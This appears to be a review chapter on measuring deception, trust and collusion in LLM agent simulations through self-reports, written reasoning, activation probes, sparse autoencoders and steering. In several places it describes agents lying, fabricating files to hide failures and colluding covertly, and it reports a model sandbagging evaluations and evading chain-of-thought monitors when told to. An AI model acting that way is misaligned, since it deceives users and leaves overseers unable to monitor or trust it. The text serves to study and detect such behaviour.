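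The model often chose the wrong action in response to indirect requests, threats and irony alike, and telling each character what the other knew did not consistently help. The paper concludes that earlier successes on theory-of-mind tests may have come from statistical associations in the training text rather than reasoning about beliefs.

However, the window example doesn't isolate that kind of reasoning very well. The listener should say that the window won't open if only the listener knows about the broken handle, or if both know but neither has been told what the other knows. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. In all three cases, the right action follows from what the listener knows about the window. The speaker's beliefs change the right action only when the listener also learns that the speaker knows about the handle, which is supposed to turn the request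 into a literal question. Even then, saying that the handle is broken would be a sensible reply.

A model that fails the simpler versions may have trouble with the story, the answer options or the format, or it may represent the speaker's belief but fail to use it. The low scores are good evidence that this simulation did not produce suitable actions, but weaker evidence about whether the model attributed beliefs. The paper acknowledges that the experiment examined only outputs. The experiment dates from November 2024 and used one small model, so it provides little evidence about current systems.

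Some of the failures arose outside the agents. After each action, the game master wrote a summary of the event and used it to work out the effects on both characters. In one case the summary omitted a character's belief that had appeared in the earlier text, and the resulting effect no longer fitted the story. The model itself rated the coherence of such effects at no more than 2.11 out of 5 on average. A researcher who scored only the final event could blame the agent for information the game master had left out.

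Success on a test can mislead as easily as failure. Lin's workflow paper cites a false-belief test on which GPT-4 scored 97.5% when an object was in a box and 0% when it was on the box. A person who reasons about what a character can see should be able to solve both versions, so the high score showed only that GPT-4 could solve the first.

### What agents report about themselves

An agent's reports about itself are uncertain evidence of its internal state, because they may not match its behaviour. Lin lists this gap among the main threats to validity in this field. For example, a model may describe itself as conscientious and then show no special care about deadlines.

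Agents' self-reports can be useful if researchers establish what the reports track. In *When Agents Lie*, agents rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5 after each round. When GPT and Claude agents played together, they at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish truthfully, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to about 4.0. The agents had not become more generous, since they still ordered the expensive dish. The ratings followed the accuracy of the announcements, which is what the agents had been asked to rate.

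This is reasonable evidence that the ratings measure perceived reliability, and a reason not to read them as goodwill. It doesn't show that the model draws on a stored state of trust. The prompt for the rating listed every player's announcement and action, so the model could have worked out a suitable number from the list. A harder test would be to ask for the rating without showing the list, or to check whether the rating predicts a choice in a different game.

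Scoring by self-report is riskier when the construct is contested. *Do Language Models Deceive?*, a study of simulated art auctions, found deception in 44% of competitive interactions, with the models classifying their own tactics under names such as "false disinterest". A model can bid low for another reason and then recognise that the bid fits this description. People also misjudge why they acted, but psychologists have long experience of when human reports are reliable.

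### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the action, so it is usually better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. If Maeve reasons that stating a false cost will raise the price, and then states it, deception for profit becomes a much more likely explanation. Reasoning with no mention of a lie is weaker evidence of honesty, because the model may not write down everything that affects its choice.

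How strongly the missing passage counts as evidence depends on the model, and this kind of evidence may be getting weaker. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

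These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show that it can hide something but don't measure how often it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI found no evidence that the model concealed messages inside innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions, so some incriminating passages may be missing because Astra made fewer bad plans. Still, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

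In simulation research, a change in how often models write down their plans can distort comparisons between them. Suppose two models each plan 40 of every 100 false statements they make. The older model writes down 36 of these plans and the newer one 20. A researcher who counts written plans will conclude that premeditated deception has almost halved, when only the rate of writing plans down has changed. Researchers could help correct for this by giving both models a known plan and measuring how often a judge detects it, provided the models express assigned plans as openly as their own.

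Architecture may matter as well as training. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra had alarmed several safety experts. This design passes information through the same layers repeatedly before the model produces its next word. The experts' main fear was that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of the reasoning steps, not that Astra's own reasoning was necessarily harder to follow. Researchers who rely on written plans today might then have no comparable measure for later models.

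### When a disposition may be all there is

For some constructs, looking for a hidden state may be a mistake. Chemistry explains why sugar dissolves, but calling sugar soluble means only that it would dissolve if put in water. Cooperativeness could be similar. If Maeve shares information, keeps promises and gives full weight across a wide range of markets, including ones where cheating would be profitable, it is not obvious what further fact would make her truly cooperative, or why a customer deciding where to shop would need to know it.

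This view suits much of what simulation studies need. Researchers don't have to assume that a language model has a human mind, and the evidence they need is behaviour under many relevant conditions. Under this view, an agent can also break its announcements often in one game and never in another without the results contradicting each other. Claude Opus 4.6 broke 61.9% of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma and none in Weakest Link, a game that pays everyone according to the lowest effort. A single honesty score would hide this difference, which can be described as a disposition to break announcements in certain kinds of game.

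Deception is a harder case, because the word normally implies an intention. A defender of the dispositional view can say that an intention also consists in a pattern of behaviour. Suppose Maeve tells customers that her cost is two coins but tells her partner that it is one, uses the true cost in her own accounts, and stops lying when a lie earns nothing. People attribute intentions to one another on such evidence without examining anyone's brain. On this view, a model that reliably behaves like a profit-seeking liar is one, even if it learned the behaviour from stories.

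On Borsboom's causal account, a pattern of behaviour is not enough to show which internal state produced it, because different states can produce the same pattern. For example, two buyers can have identical records even if only one of them is trusting.

Even someone who thinks deception is only a disposition has a reason to study the model's internals. No study can test every condition, and the untested ones may matter most once an agent is used outside the simulation. Knowing how an agent playing a merchant produces its lies would help a researcher predict what it will do when a customer asks for a receipt, for example, and choose the next test.

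## Reading constructs from a model's activations

Before the model that plays Maeve produces the first word of a reply, it turns the whole conversation into long lists of numbers called activations. Each layer of the model computes one list, or vector, for every token (a word or part of a word), using the layer below and earlier tokens. If the model keeps track of what Maeve paid for the apples, or of the fact that her claim is false, that information must be in these vectors. The vectors might therefore show which of two buyers with identical records estimates the seller's honesty and which only responds to friendly wording. Researchers can record activations if they run an open model themselves, but usually only the developer can record those of a closed model.

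### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. To build one for deception, a researcher might collect a thousand statements by merchants, label each as honest or deceptive, and have the model process them. For each statement, the researcher saves the vector $\mathbf{h}$ from one layer, often near the middle of the model. Training then looks for a vector of weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ that make the score

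$$s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b = \sum_k w_k h_k + b$$

high for deceptive statements and low for honest ones. In logistic regression, the most common method, $1/(1+e^{-s})$ is the estimated probability that the statement is deceptive. If a tiny model had $\mathbf{h} = (2, 1)$ and training had found $\mathbf{w} = (1.5, -0.5)$ and $b = -1$, the score would be 1.5 and the probability 0.82. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a statement lies along it.

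Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, so a probe can easily fit coincidental patterns in its training examples. Researchers therefore test it on examples they held back, and preferably also in a setting that looks quite different, such as another game with other prompts.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive statement scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three deceptive statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive statement scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that honest statements tend to score higher than deceptive ones.

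AUROC describes a ranking, but counting lies or raising an alarm requires choosing a threshold. In this example, the threshold must be at least 0.8 to avoid flagging any honest merchant, and it then detects only one lie in three.

### Features without labels

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need anyone to label examples before training. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct the original vector from that list:

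$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. The network does best if it describes each vector with a few features that recur across many texts. These often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as haggling or an apology.

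After an autoencoder has learned its features, a person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a short description of it. Because the labels are added afterwards, an autoencoder can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to look for. But the description is a guess based on examples and needs validation as much as the name of any other score. A construct such as trust may also be spread over many features or resemble none of them.

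### Detecting impostors

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested both methods in a version of the video game of the same name. Five crewmates carry out tasks on a spaceship while two impostors try to kill them without getting caught. In meetings, the players discuss whom they suspect and vote to eject someone. The prompts contained the rules but no examples of deception, and impostors came up with their own alibis.

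The probes read layer 20 of the 40 layers in Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft. The researchers trained them on several datasets, including right and wrong answers to factual questions (TruthfulQA), the same questions with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest (DishonestQA), and contrasting pairs from earlier research on honesty (RepEng). They also trained probes on the game itself for comparison. GPT-4o mini labeled the game data by rating every action for lying, meaning factual falsehood, and for deception, meaning an attempt to mislead that might use true statements.

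The probe trained on RepEng reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, although its training data did not include the game. Probes trained on the two question sets also did well. For probes trained on instructions to be dishonest, AUROC stayed above 0.95 even when they scored only the deceptive statement and not the agent's written reasoning. This would be useful for models whose written reasoning no longer includes all of their planning.

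The researchers chose the autoencoder features that differed most between honest and dishonest answers in DishonestQA and checked how well each one separated impostors from crewmates.

| Description of the feature | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud or deceptive behaviour | 0.675 |
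| The assistant is transparent about its limitations | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The last feature was more active for crewmates than for impostors, although its description might have led a researcher to choose it as a measure of deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond to people analysing deception rather than practising it. Crewmates spend much of each meeting analysing deception.

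### Deception, role, topic or tone

The probe's transfer to a new game shows that it detects something more general than the phrasing of its training examples, but doesn't establish that it detects deception. Each impostor's prompt contains the words "You are an Impostor" and a list of the impostors, and GPT-4o mini was also given the player's role when it assigned the deception labels. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report that these labels correlate very strongly with the role and acknowledge that the probes might work for uninteresting reasons of this kind.

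Invented figures show how far a role detector could get. Suppose impostors make 100 statements, of which 80 are lies, and crewmates make 250, all true. A probe that recognises the role and nothing else gives every impostor a score of 1 and every crewmate a score of 0. Each lie then outranks the 250 true statements by crewmates and ties with the 20 by impostors, so the AUROC for lying is

$$\frac{250 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 20}{270} \approx 0.96$$

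The same probe would have an AUROC of 0.5 on impostors' statements alone, so an overall AUROC of 0.94 doesn't show that a probe can tell an impostor's lies from the same impostor's true statements.

Scoring only the agent's own words, and not its prompt, doesn't remove the problem, because the model carries information forward from earlier tokens. The activations for "I was fixing the wiring" can still encode that the speaker is an impostor.

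The probe may also be responding to topic or tone. It sometimes fired on harmless uses of words such as "suspicion". It also responded to deception by the other impostor. The researchers count this as a success, but it would be a serious fault in a simulation with several agents. If Maeve's score rises when she reads a customer's lie, a researcher might record the victim as the deceiver.

Some discriminant evidence comes from plain TruthfulQA, where probes trained on dishonesty failed to separate right from wrong answers. The model had been given each answer and had not chosen to mislead anyone. When it continued from a false answer, it often drifted back to the truth. For example, it completed a false claim about crossed eyes by saying that the eyes would become tired and sore. The probes therefore don't simply detect falsehood. But these questions came without any instruction to be dishonest,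 so a probe that detected such instructions would fail on them too. The probe trained on TruthfulQA had good results even though its training examples contained no such instruction, which counts against this explanation, at least for that probe.

More specific comparisons could separate the explanations.

| What the probe may detect | Comparison | Result if it measures the speaker's deception |
|---|---|---|
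| The role instruction | True and deceptive statements by the same impostor | Deceptive statements score higher |
| The topic | A crewmate's honest accusation of lying and an impostor's false alibi | The alibi scores higher |
| The tone | Honest and deceptive statements in the same calm style | The difference remains |
| Someone else's deception | A crewmate before and after reading an impostor's lie | The crewmate's score stays low |
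| Facts available in the text | The probe and a text classifier that has the same prompt and transcript | The probe predicts something the classifier misses |

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso published their game logs and probe weights, so other researchers could make the comparison within impostors without running new games. They would need a judge who doesn't know the players' roles to label the statements by checking them against the game record.

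### Signals before the lie

A probe that detects a plan to deceive should work before the agent says anything false. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, looked for such an early signal in tasks that don't assign a deceptive role. Their Qwen3-14B agent encountered a broken tool or a missing file and could either report the problem or hide it, for instance by fabricating the file. The researchers marked the first step that revealed the outcome and gave their detector only activations from before that step. They trained it on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500, with each set split evenly between honest and deceptive runs.

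The detector averages a run's activations in every layer and uses a learned similarity measure, not a linear probe, to compare the averages with stored examples of honest and deceptive runs. Its AUROC was 0.894 when it had every earlier step and 0.904 when the researchers left out the last seven. The second figure probably comes from a different mix of runs, because only long runs have more than seven earlier steps.

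Li and colleagues then tested eight such detectors using only the steps at the start. The mean AUROC was 51.2%, or about chance, with the first step alone, and rose to 80.0% with the first ten. They conclude that deception develops gradually inside the agent.

The evidence also allows other explanations. Only runs with ten steps before the decision can contribute to the last figure, so the rise may partly reflect which runs were long enough to be included. With eleven steps, most of the detectors fell back to about chance, which a steadily growing signal doesn't explain. The detector could also be picking up circumstances that accumulate during a run rather than a plan. For example, an agent that has already met several errors may be more likely to fabricate a result.

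The researchers addressed part of this problem by penalising the detector during training for exploiting differences between task types. A further control would compare runs of the same task. The agent ran at temperature zero, so each task normally had one outcome. At a higher temperature, the same missing file might lead to an honest report in one run and a fabrication in another. A detector that separated these runs before their transcripts differed in any relevant way would be much more interesting. Comparing the detector with a text classifier that reads the transcript up to the same step would also show how much the activations add.

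Li and colleagues label outcomes and describe their signals as predictors of behaviour, not direct evidence of deceptive intent. The detector is therefore useful as an early warning even if it relies on circumstances, but a study of intent would need the extra controls.

### Different kinds of deception

A deceptive agent may state a falsehood (falsification), leave something out (concealment) or choose evasive words (equivocation), and one probe may not detect all three. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained separate probes for each. Their agents carried out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures that included orders from an authority and faulty tools. A language-model judge compared the agents' reports with a record of what they had observed and done.

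The table shows how the probes performed on runs by Gemini agents. The last three columns give the share of deceptive runs the probes caught when the researchers allowed false alarms on 1%, 2% or 5% of neutral turns.

| Detector | AUROC | At 1% | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Alarm if any of the three probes fires | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

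The high AUROC doesn't show the large difference between strict and lenient thresholds. Even the strict one may be too lenient, because the false-alarm rate applies to each turn and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If all turns were neutral and independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs, and a 5% rate would flag 56%.

The results are weak evidence about concealment and equivocation, because 37 of the 39 deceptive runs in the combined test were falsifications. Researchers who want to measure strategic silence would need a test with many more cases of concealment. The combined alarm caught fewer runs than the falsification probe alone at the 2% and 5% thresholds, probably because the other two probes added false alarms, so all three needed stricter thresholds to stay within the same false-alarm limit.

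Zhang and colleagues fed the Gemini transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. Replaying transcripts this way makes it possible to study agents that run on closed models, but it limits what the probes can measure. GLM can represent the contradiction between a report and a tool's output whether the Gemini agent meant to mislead or made a mistake. The probe then works as a text monitor, and a high score is evidence about the transcript rather than about the internal state of the agent that produced it.

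### Combining several agents

Some constructs, such as collusion, are properties of a group. Colluding agents communicate and then act together to others' harm, which may be hard to recognise in any one agent. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark for testing whether collusion can be detected from the activations of several agents. In the training scenarios, four agents sit on a committee, and in half the runs two of them are told to steer its vote while hiding their coordination.

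A linear probe first gives each agent a score. Let $s_{[1]}$ to $s_{[4]}$ be the four scores from highest to lowest. Two of the five methods that the researchers tested are

$$S_{\text{peak}} = s_{[1]}, \qquad S_{\text{split}} = \frac{s_{[1]}+s_{[2]}}{2} - \frac{s_{[3]}+s_{[4]}}{2}$$

Suppose four apple merchants score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The peak is 0.9 and the split is 0.70, as one would expect if two were colluding. If all four are discussing a theft, their scores might instead be 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The peak is the same, but the split is only 0.10. Comparing agents in the same conversation removes some of the effect of a shared topic or tone, but not the effect of instructions that only some of them have.

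Another method measures how similar the agents' activation vectors are to one another, without using the individual scores. The remaining two methods train another classifier on all four agents' scores or activations.

The researchers trained the methods on the committees, then tested them on six new families of tasks, such as code review and news editing, and on a card game in which the public conversation gave little sign of collusion. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods.

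| Model | New tasks | Card game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

*The figures for GPT-OSS on new tasks come from three of the six families.*

No method was best throughout. For GPT-OSS in the card game, similarity between agents reached 0.99, while the split reached only 0.40. Someone monitoring a new simulation has to choose a method beforehand, so the best result in each row overstates the performance they should expect. The methods again missed many collusive runs at strict thresholds. On the new tasks, the best method for Llama caught 38% of collusive runs with false alarms in 1% of honest ones. Performance on these tasks also fell when two colluders were hidden among eight agents instead of four, with a best AUROC of about 0.64 for Qwen3-32B.

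In the card game, activations seemed to add a great deal to the transcript, though the comparison wasn't quite equal. Language-model monitors without relevant examples could not separate collusive runs from honest ones, and Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 even after seeing examples from the probes' training data. But the monitors read only the agents' communication, whereas each agent's activations also depend on its private system prompt. If that prompt contains an instruction to collude, the task would also be easy for a monitor that could read it.

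To guard against probes that merely recognise a prompt, Rose and colleagues varied names, instruction styles and subject matter, and tested the probe on subject areas missing from its training data. They also trained a "null probe" to distinguish two random groups of honest agents, and it performed near chance. This shows that the procedure doesn't find differences between arbitrary groups of agents. But the null probe can't rule out that the real probe detects instructions to collude, because no honest agent received such instructions. A closer control would give honest agents a private conversation and an instruction to coordinate on something harmless, such as their speaking order.

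The researchers came closer to such a test by using another group's task, in which nobody told the agents to collude. Two agents had to check each other's work, but a bug kept them from sending enough of it for a proper check, and they sometimes approved it anyway. The five methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73, and three did no better than chance.

One would expect this if the probes mainly detect an instruction to collude. But the collusion label is also doubtful. A judge found reasoning about collusion in the text of only 2 of the 229 rounds that counted as collusive, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may have judged poorly rather than colluded. A low AUROC could therefore mean either that the probe misses spontaneous collusion or that there was little collusion to find.

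### Finding patterns in Diplomacy

The probes in these studies look for a construct that the researchers had already chosen. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead used a sparse autoencoder to find out what changes as an agent learns. They trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and often break them. They then ran the agent's transcripts through a Gemma model and used an autoencoder with 262,000 features to look for features that became more or less active over the 25 steps of training. As with AgentDecept's probes, the activations came from a model processing the text, not from the agent.

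Many single features were too narrow to be informative, so a language model grouped features with similar descriptions. One group concerned an agent correcting itself mid-thought, and another an agent adopting the manner of Napoleon. To test each hypothesis, the researchers gave three language models one excerpt from early in training and one from late in training, and asked which came first, with and without the hypothesis. Including the hypothesis significantly improved the answers for 90% of the grouped features, 45% of the single features and 21% of the hypotheses that another language model had derived from summaries of the games.

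This comparison favours patterns that are visible in a short passage, because each excerpt had only 250 tokens. The excerpt that matched the hypothesis came from passages where the feature was active. One hypothesis from the summaries, that agents proposed pacts with powers they were secretly planning to attack, did not pass. Of the published examples, it is the closest to strategic deception, but recognising it requires seeing both the proposal and the secret plan, which may be thousands of words apart.

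In user studies, features that seemed interesting and helpful could still be "worse than useless" to participants, though some of the hypotheses did help. When the researchers added information from the analysis to an untrained agent's prompt, its score rose by 14.2%.

The conference abstract of *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also describes agents extending a rewarded behaviour to similar actions that earned no reward. The training gave a small reward for each message sent during certain phases, so a researcher who used the number of messages to measure cooperativeness might have been measuring the effect of that reward. An autoencoder can help researchers discover such habits, and researchers can then test whether the habits distort a study's scores.

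### Readable information that the model doesn't use

Even a probe that passes all these controls may detect something that plays no part in the agent's decision. A model's activations contain a lot of information about its prompt, and later layers use only some of it for a given choice. For example, a probe may easily recover the customer's name from the activations even though the name has no effect on Maeve's price.

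Training a probe can't show whether the model uses the quantity the probe reads. Suppose a model has only two activations. Let $h_1$ be 1 if the prompt calls the agent an impostor and 0 otherwise, and let $h_2$ be the expected gain from lying. The model lies whenever $h_2$ is positive and ignores $h_1$. If $h_2$ is positive for impostors and never for crewmates, a probe with $\mathbf{w} = (1, 0)$ predicts lies as well as one with $\mathbf{w} = (0, 1)$, even though $h_1$ doesn't affect the model's decision.

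Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found something similar in a real model. Probes trained on subsets of the same data pointed in different directions but separated the examples about equally well. Many directions in a high-dimensional space can separate the same two groups, so a probe's weights don't identify the calculation that leads the agent to lie.

A flexible detector can also combine facts that the model never combined. If the activations separately contain what Maeve paid and what she claims to have paid, the detector may learn to compare the two and classify the claim as false, even though the model never compared them. A linear probe is less able to do this, which is one reason to prefer it for measurement. But if a linear probe fails to detect a construct, that is weak evidence that the construct is absent, because the model may represent it in another layer or in a form that no single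 direction captures.

Borsboom holds that a measure is valid only if the attribute causes the score. For a behavioural score, this means the state the probe reads must affect what the agent does. To establish that, researchers have to change the activations and check whether Maeve then quotes a different price.

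## Changing activations to test what drives a decision

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to see whether its behaviour changes. In the simplest version, a researcher chooses a layer and adds a vector to the activations there:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lambda\mathbf{w}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the original activation vector, $\mathbf{w}$ is a direction that may represent a construct, and $\lambda$ is the dose. The prompt and the model's weights stay the same, but every later layer computes from $\mathbf{h}'$.

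The invented impostor model lied whenever the expected gain from lying, $h_2$, was positive, regardless of its role, $h_1$. Suppose an impostor has $\mathbf{h} = (1, 0.5)$. Subtracting $(1, 0)$ gives $(0, 0.5)$. A probe for the role now classifies the speaker as a crewmate, but the model still lies. Subtracting $(0, 1)$ instead gives $(1, -0.5)$, and the model stops lying. The probes for role and expected gain predicted lies equally well, but only expected gain drives the decision.

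Evidence that a direction $\mathbf{w}$ drives a decision has to come from the model's behaviour. Adding a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to the activation $\mathbf{h}$ always changes the score of a probe that reads along $\mathbf{w}$, whether or not the model uses that direction.

### Dose, direction and controls

A large enough push to a model's activations in almost any direction will disturb the model. If steering stops Maeve from claiming that she paid two coins for her apples, it may have made her more honest, or it may have damaged the model's ability to follow the conversation. If small doses make false claims a little rarer, larger doses make them rarer still and negative doses make them more common, the model's position along $\mathbf{w}$ probably affects what she claims. Damage would explain this pattern less well, because it would be more likely to change her behaviour in the same way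 whichever sign the dose has.

The response should also be specific. A direction for deception should change Maeve's claims about her costs but not her arithmetic, and a random vector of the same length should have much less effect. Even then, the vector may change the answer directly rather than the reason for it. Activations near the end of the network largely determine the next word, so a vector added there might just make "one" more likely than "two". Researchers can check this by changing the format so that the same choice requires a different word.

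Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, show why it matters to test both positive and negative doses. They built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from the average difference between altruistic and self-interested answers to 50 moral dilemmas. They tested it in several games, including the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, who has no say. The unsteered model gave $15 of its $100 on average, and at a dose of 3 it gave $55. Mild negative doses made it slightly more selfish, as expected, but doses below −2 made it give more again.

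Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of a single direction. Another possibility is that the intervention damaged the model's ability to answer, because at large doses its answers became less coherent and occasionally switched between English and Chinese. The results from positive doses are therefore reasonable evidence that the vector promotes giving, but the results from negative doses don't show that removing it produces selfishness.

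They also tested a forgiveness vector in a game where the model decided how much money to entrust to a partner who had betrayed it before. Steering towards forgiveness made the model's answers sound more forgiving to a language-model judge, but the model sent less money. It wrote about cautiously rebuilding confidence and sent about $30. Scoring only the conversation would have made the steering look successful.

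### Gender in the dictator game

In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) tried to change how a social variable affects a model's decisions. Llama 3.1-8B played the dictator in a dictator game, with a random gender and an age between 20 and 60. The instructions stated whether the dictator could only give money or could also take it from the other player, and whether the two would meet afterwards.

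Ma ran 1,000 trials without steering and kept the 571 in which the model correctly worked out the final amounts. The model gave half in 371 of them and nothing in the other 200. A logistic regression estimated how each variable changed the log-odds of giving. The coefficient for a female persona was 0.211, so the odds of giving were 1.24 times those for a male persona. The 95% interval ran from −0.153 to 0.575, so the true effect could have been zero. The instructions and the prospect of meeting had clear effects, with coefficients of 1.059 and 0.815.

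Ma then constructed a gender vector in three steps. With $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ for the average activations in a group of trials, the initial vector is the difference of means:

$$\mathbf{v}_G = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{female}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{male}}$$

The other variables are random, so their effects roughly cancel out. Some overlap may remain, for instance if the model associates women with youth. The next step removes whatever part of the gender vector lies along the age vector $\mathbf{v}_A$, and does the same for the other variables:

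$$\mathbf{v}_{G|A} = \mathbf{v}_G - \frac{\mathbf{v}_G\cdot\mathbf{v}_A}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_A\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{v}_A$$

The last step uses a decision vector $\mathbf{v}_D$, the difference in activations between giving $10 and giving nothing. It keeps only the part of the gender vector that lies along the decision vector:

$$\mathbf{p}_G = \frac{\mathbf{v}_{G|A}\cdot\mathbf{v}_D}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_D\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{v}_D$$

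In a made-up example, $\mathbf{v}_G = (3, 1)$, $\mathbf{v}_A = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{v}_D = (2, 2)$. Removing the overlap with the age vector $\mathbf{v}_A$ from $\mathbf{v}_G$ leaves $(0, 1)$, and projecting this onto the decision vector $\mathbf{v}_D$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$.

Ma added $\alpha\mathbf{p}_G$ to the activations at one layer at a time, testing 61 values of the dose $\alpha$ at each of 31 layers. For each of these 1,891 interventions, the model played another 1,000 trials, and Ma repeated the regression. If the method worked as intended, the gender coefficient should have risen with the dose.

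The correlation between dose and coefficient was below 0.05 in absolute value. The coefficient was statistically significant in 320 interventions and positive in 315 of these, even though many of the doses were meant to steer away from "female". Ma acknowledges the lack of a clear pattern and suggests complex interactions inside the model as an explanation, but still presents the 320 significant results as evidence that steering can substantially change how gender relates to giving.

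### How many results would be significant without steering?

A simple calculation, which is not in Ma's article, suggests another explanation. Suppose that steering had no effect and the true gender coefficient was 0.211 in every run. The width of the original interval implies a standard error of

$$\frac{0.575 + 0.153}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 0.186$$

A run produces a significant positive coefficient if its estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of this is

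$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.211}{0.186} - 1.96\right) \approx 0.20$$

The probability of a significant negative coefficient is only about 0.001, so if the unsteered experiment were repeated 1,891 times, only about two of the nearly 390 significant coefficients would be negative. Ma found fewer significant coefficients, 320 in total, of which 315 were positive and 5 negative. If the true coefficient were slightly lower, at 0.184, the repeated experiments would give 315 significant positive results and 3 negative ones.

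The calculation assumes the same true coefficient in every run, normally distributed estimates, and standard errors equal to the original one. The later runs had more usable trials, so their standard errors were probably somewhat smaller, which would raise the expected number. The most uncertain assumption is the coefficient's value. If it were zero, chance alone would produce about 47 significant results of each sign. The lopsided count is therefore some evidence that female personas gave slightly more often in this game, but it isn't evidence that steering contributed to the difference.

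The layer and the dose also seem to have made no difference to the model's accuracy. Across the interventions, an average of 615.47 trials in 1,000 passed the check on the final amounts, with a standard deviation of 15.33. This is close to the standard deviation expected if every trial had the same 61.5% chance of passing, which is $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.615 \times 0.385}$, or 15.4.

Ma notes that the average was well above the original 571. The original run may have been unusual, or may have differed from the later ones in some other way. Ma proposes that the nudge helped the model make a clearer decision and keep to the answer format, but this seems less likely because nudges in opposite directions, at any layer and almost any strength, would have to help equally.

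The data may already contain a better test. If the 61 doses were evenly spaced from −30 to 30, one of them was zero, and 31 of the interventions added nothing. Comparing these runs with the others would show whether steering changed the gender coefficient, without relying on the assumptions above.

Ma also notes that the significant positive coefficients ranged continuously from 0.32 to 0.66, so a researcher could choose the intervention that gives a desired effect size. If the differences are mostly chance, this will fail because of the winner's curse seen in the hotel audit. An intervention chosen for a coefficient of 0.60 would then probably produce one near 0.2 on a second run.

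### The same vector for everyone

The method's formula gives a reason to expect this result. As published, it adds the same vector to every trial in a run, whether the persona is male or female. Suppose each unit of dose changes the log-odds of giving by $c$. Let $G$ be 1 for a female persona and 0 for a male one. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{give})}{1-P(\text{give})} = \beta_0 + \beta_G G + \dots + \alpha c$$

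The term $\alpha c$ is the same for both genders, so it changes the intercept $\beta_0$ but not the gender coefficient $\beta_G$. The coefficient would change only if the vector's effect depended on the persona. To widen the gender gap directly, a researcher could add the vector to female trials and subtract it from male ones.

Another problem is that projecting the vector removes what was specific to gender, because the projected vector of any variable, including $\mathbf{p}_G$, is a multiple of the decision vector. In the invented example, removing the overlap with gender from the age vector leaves $(0.1, -0.3)$, whose projection is $(-0.1, -0.1)$. Adding this projected age vector at a dose of −5 is the same as adding the projected gender vector, $(0.5, 0.5)$, at a dose of 1. The projected gender vector also overlaps with age again, so the projection has undone the previous step.

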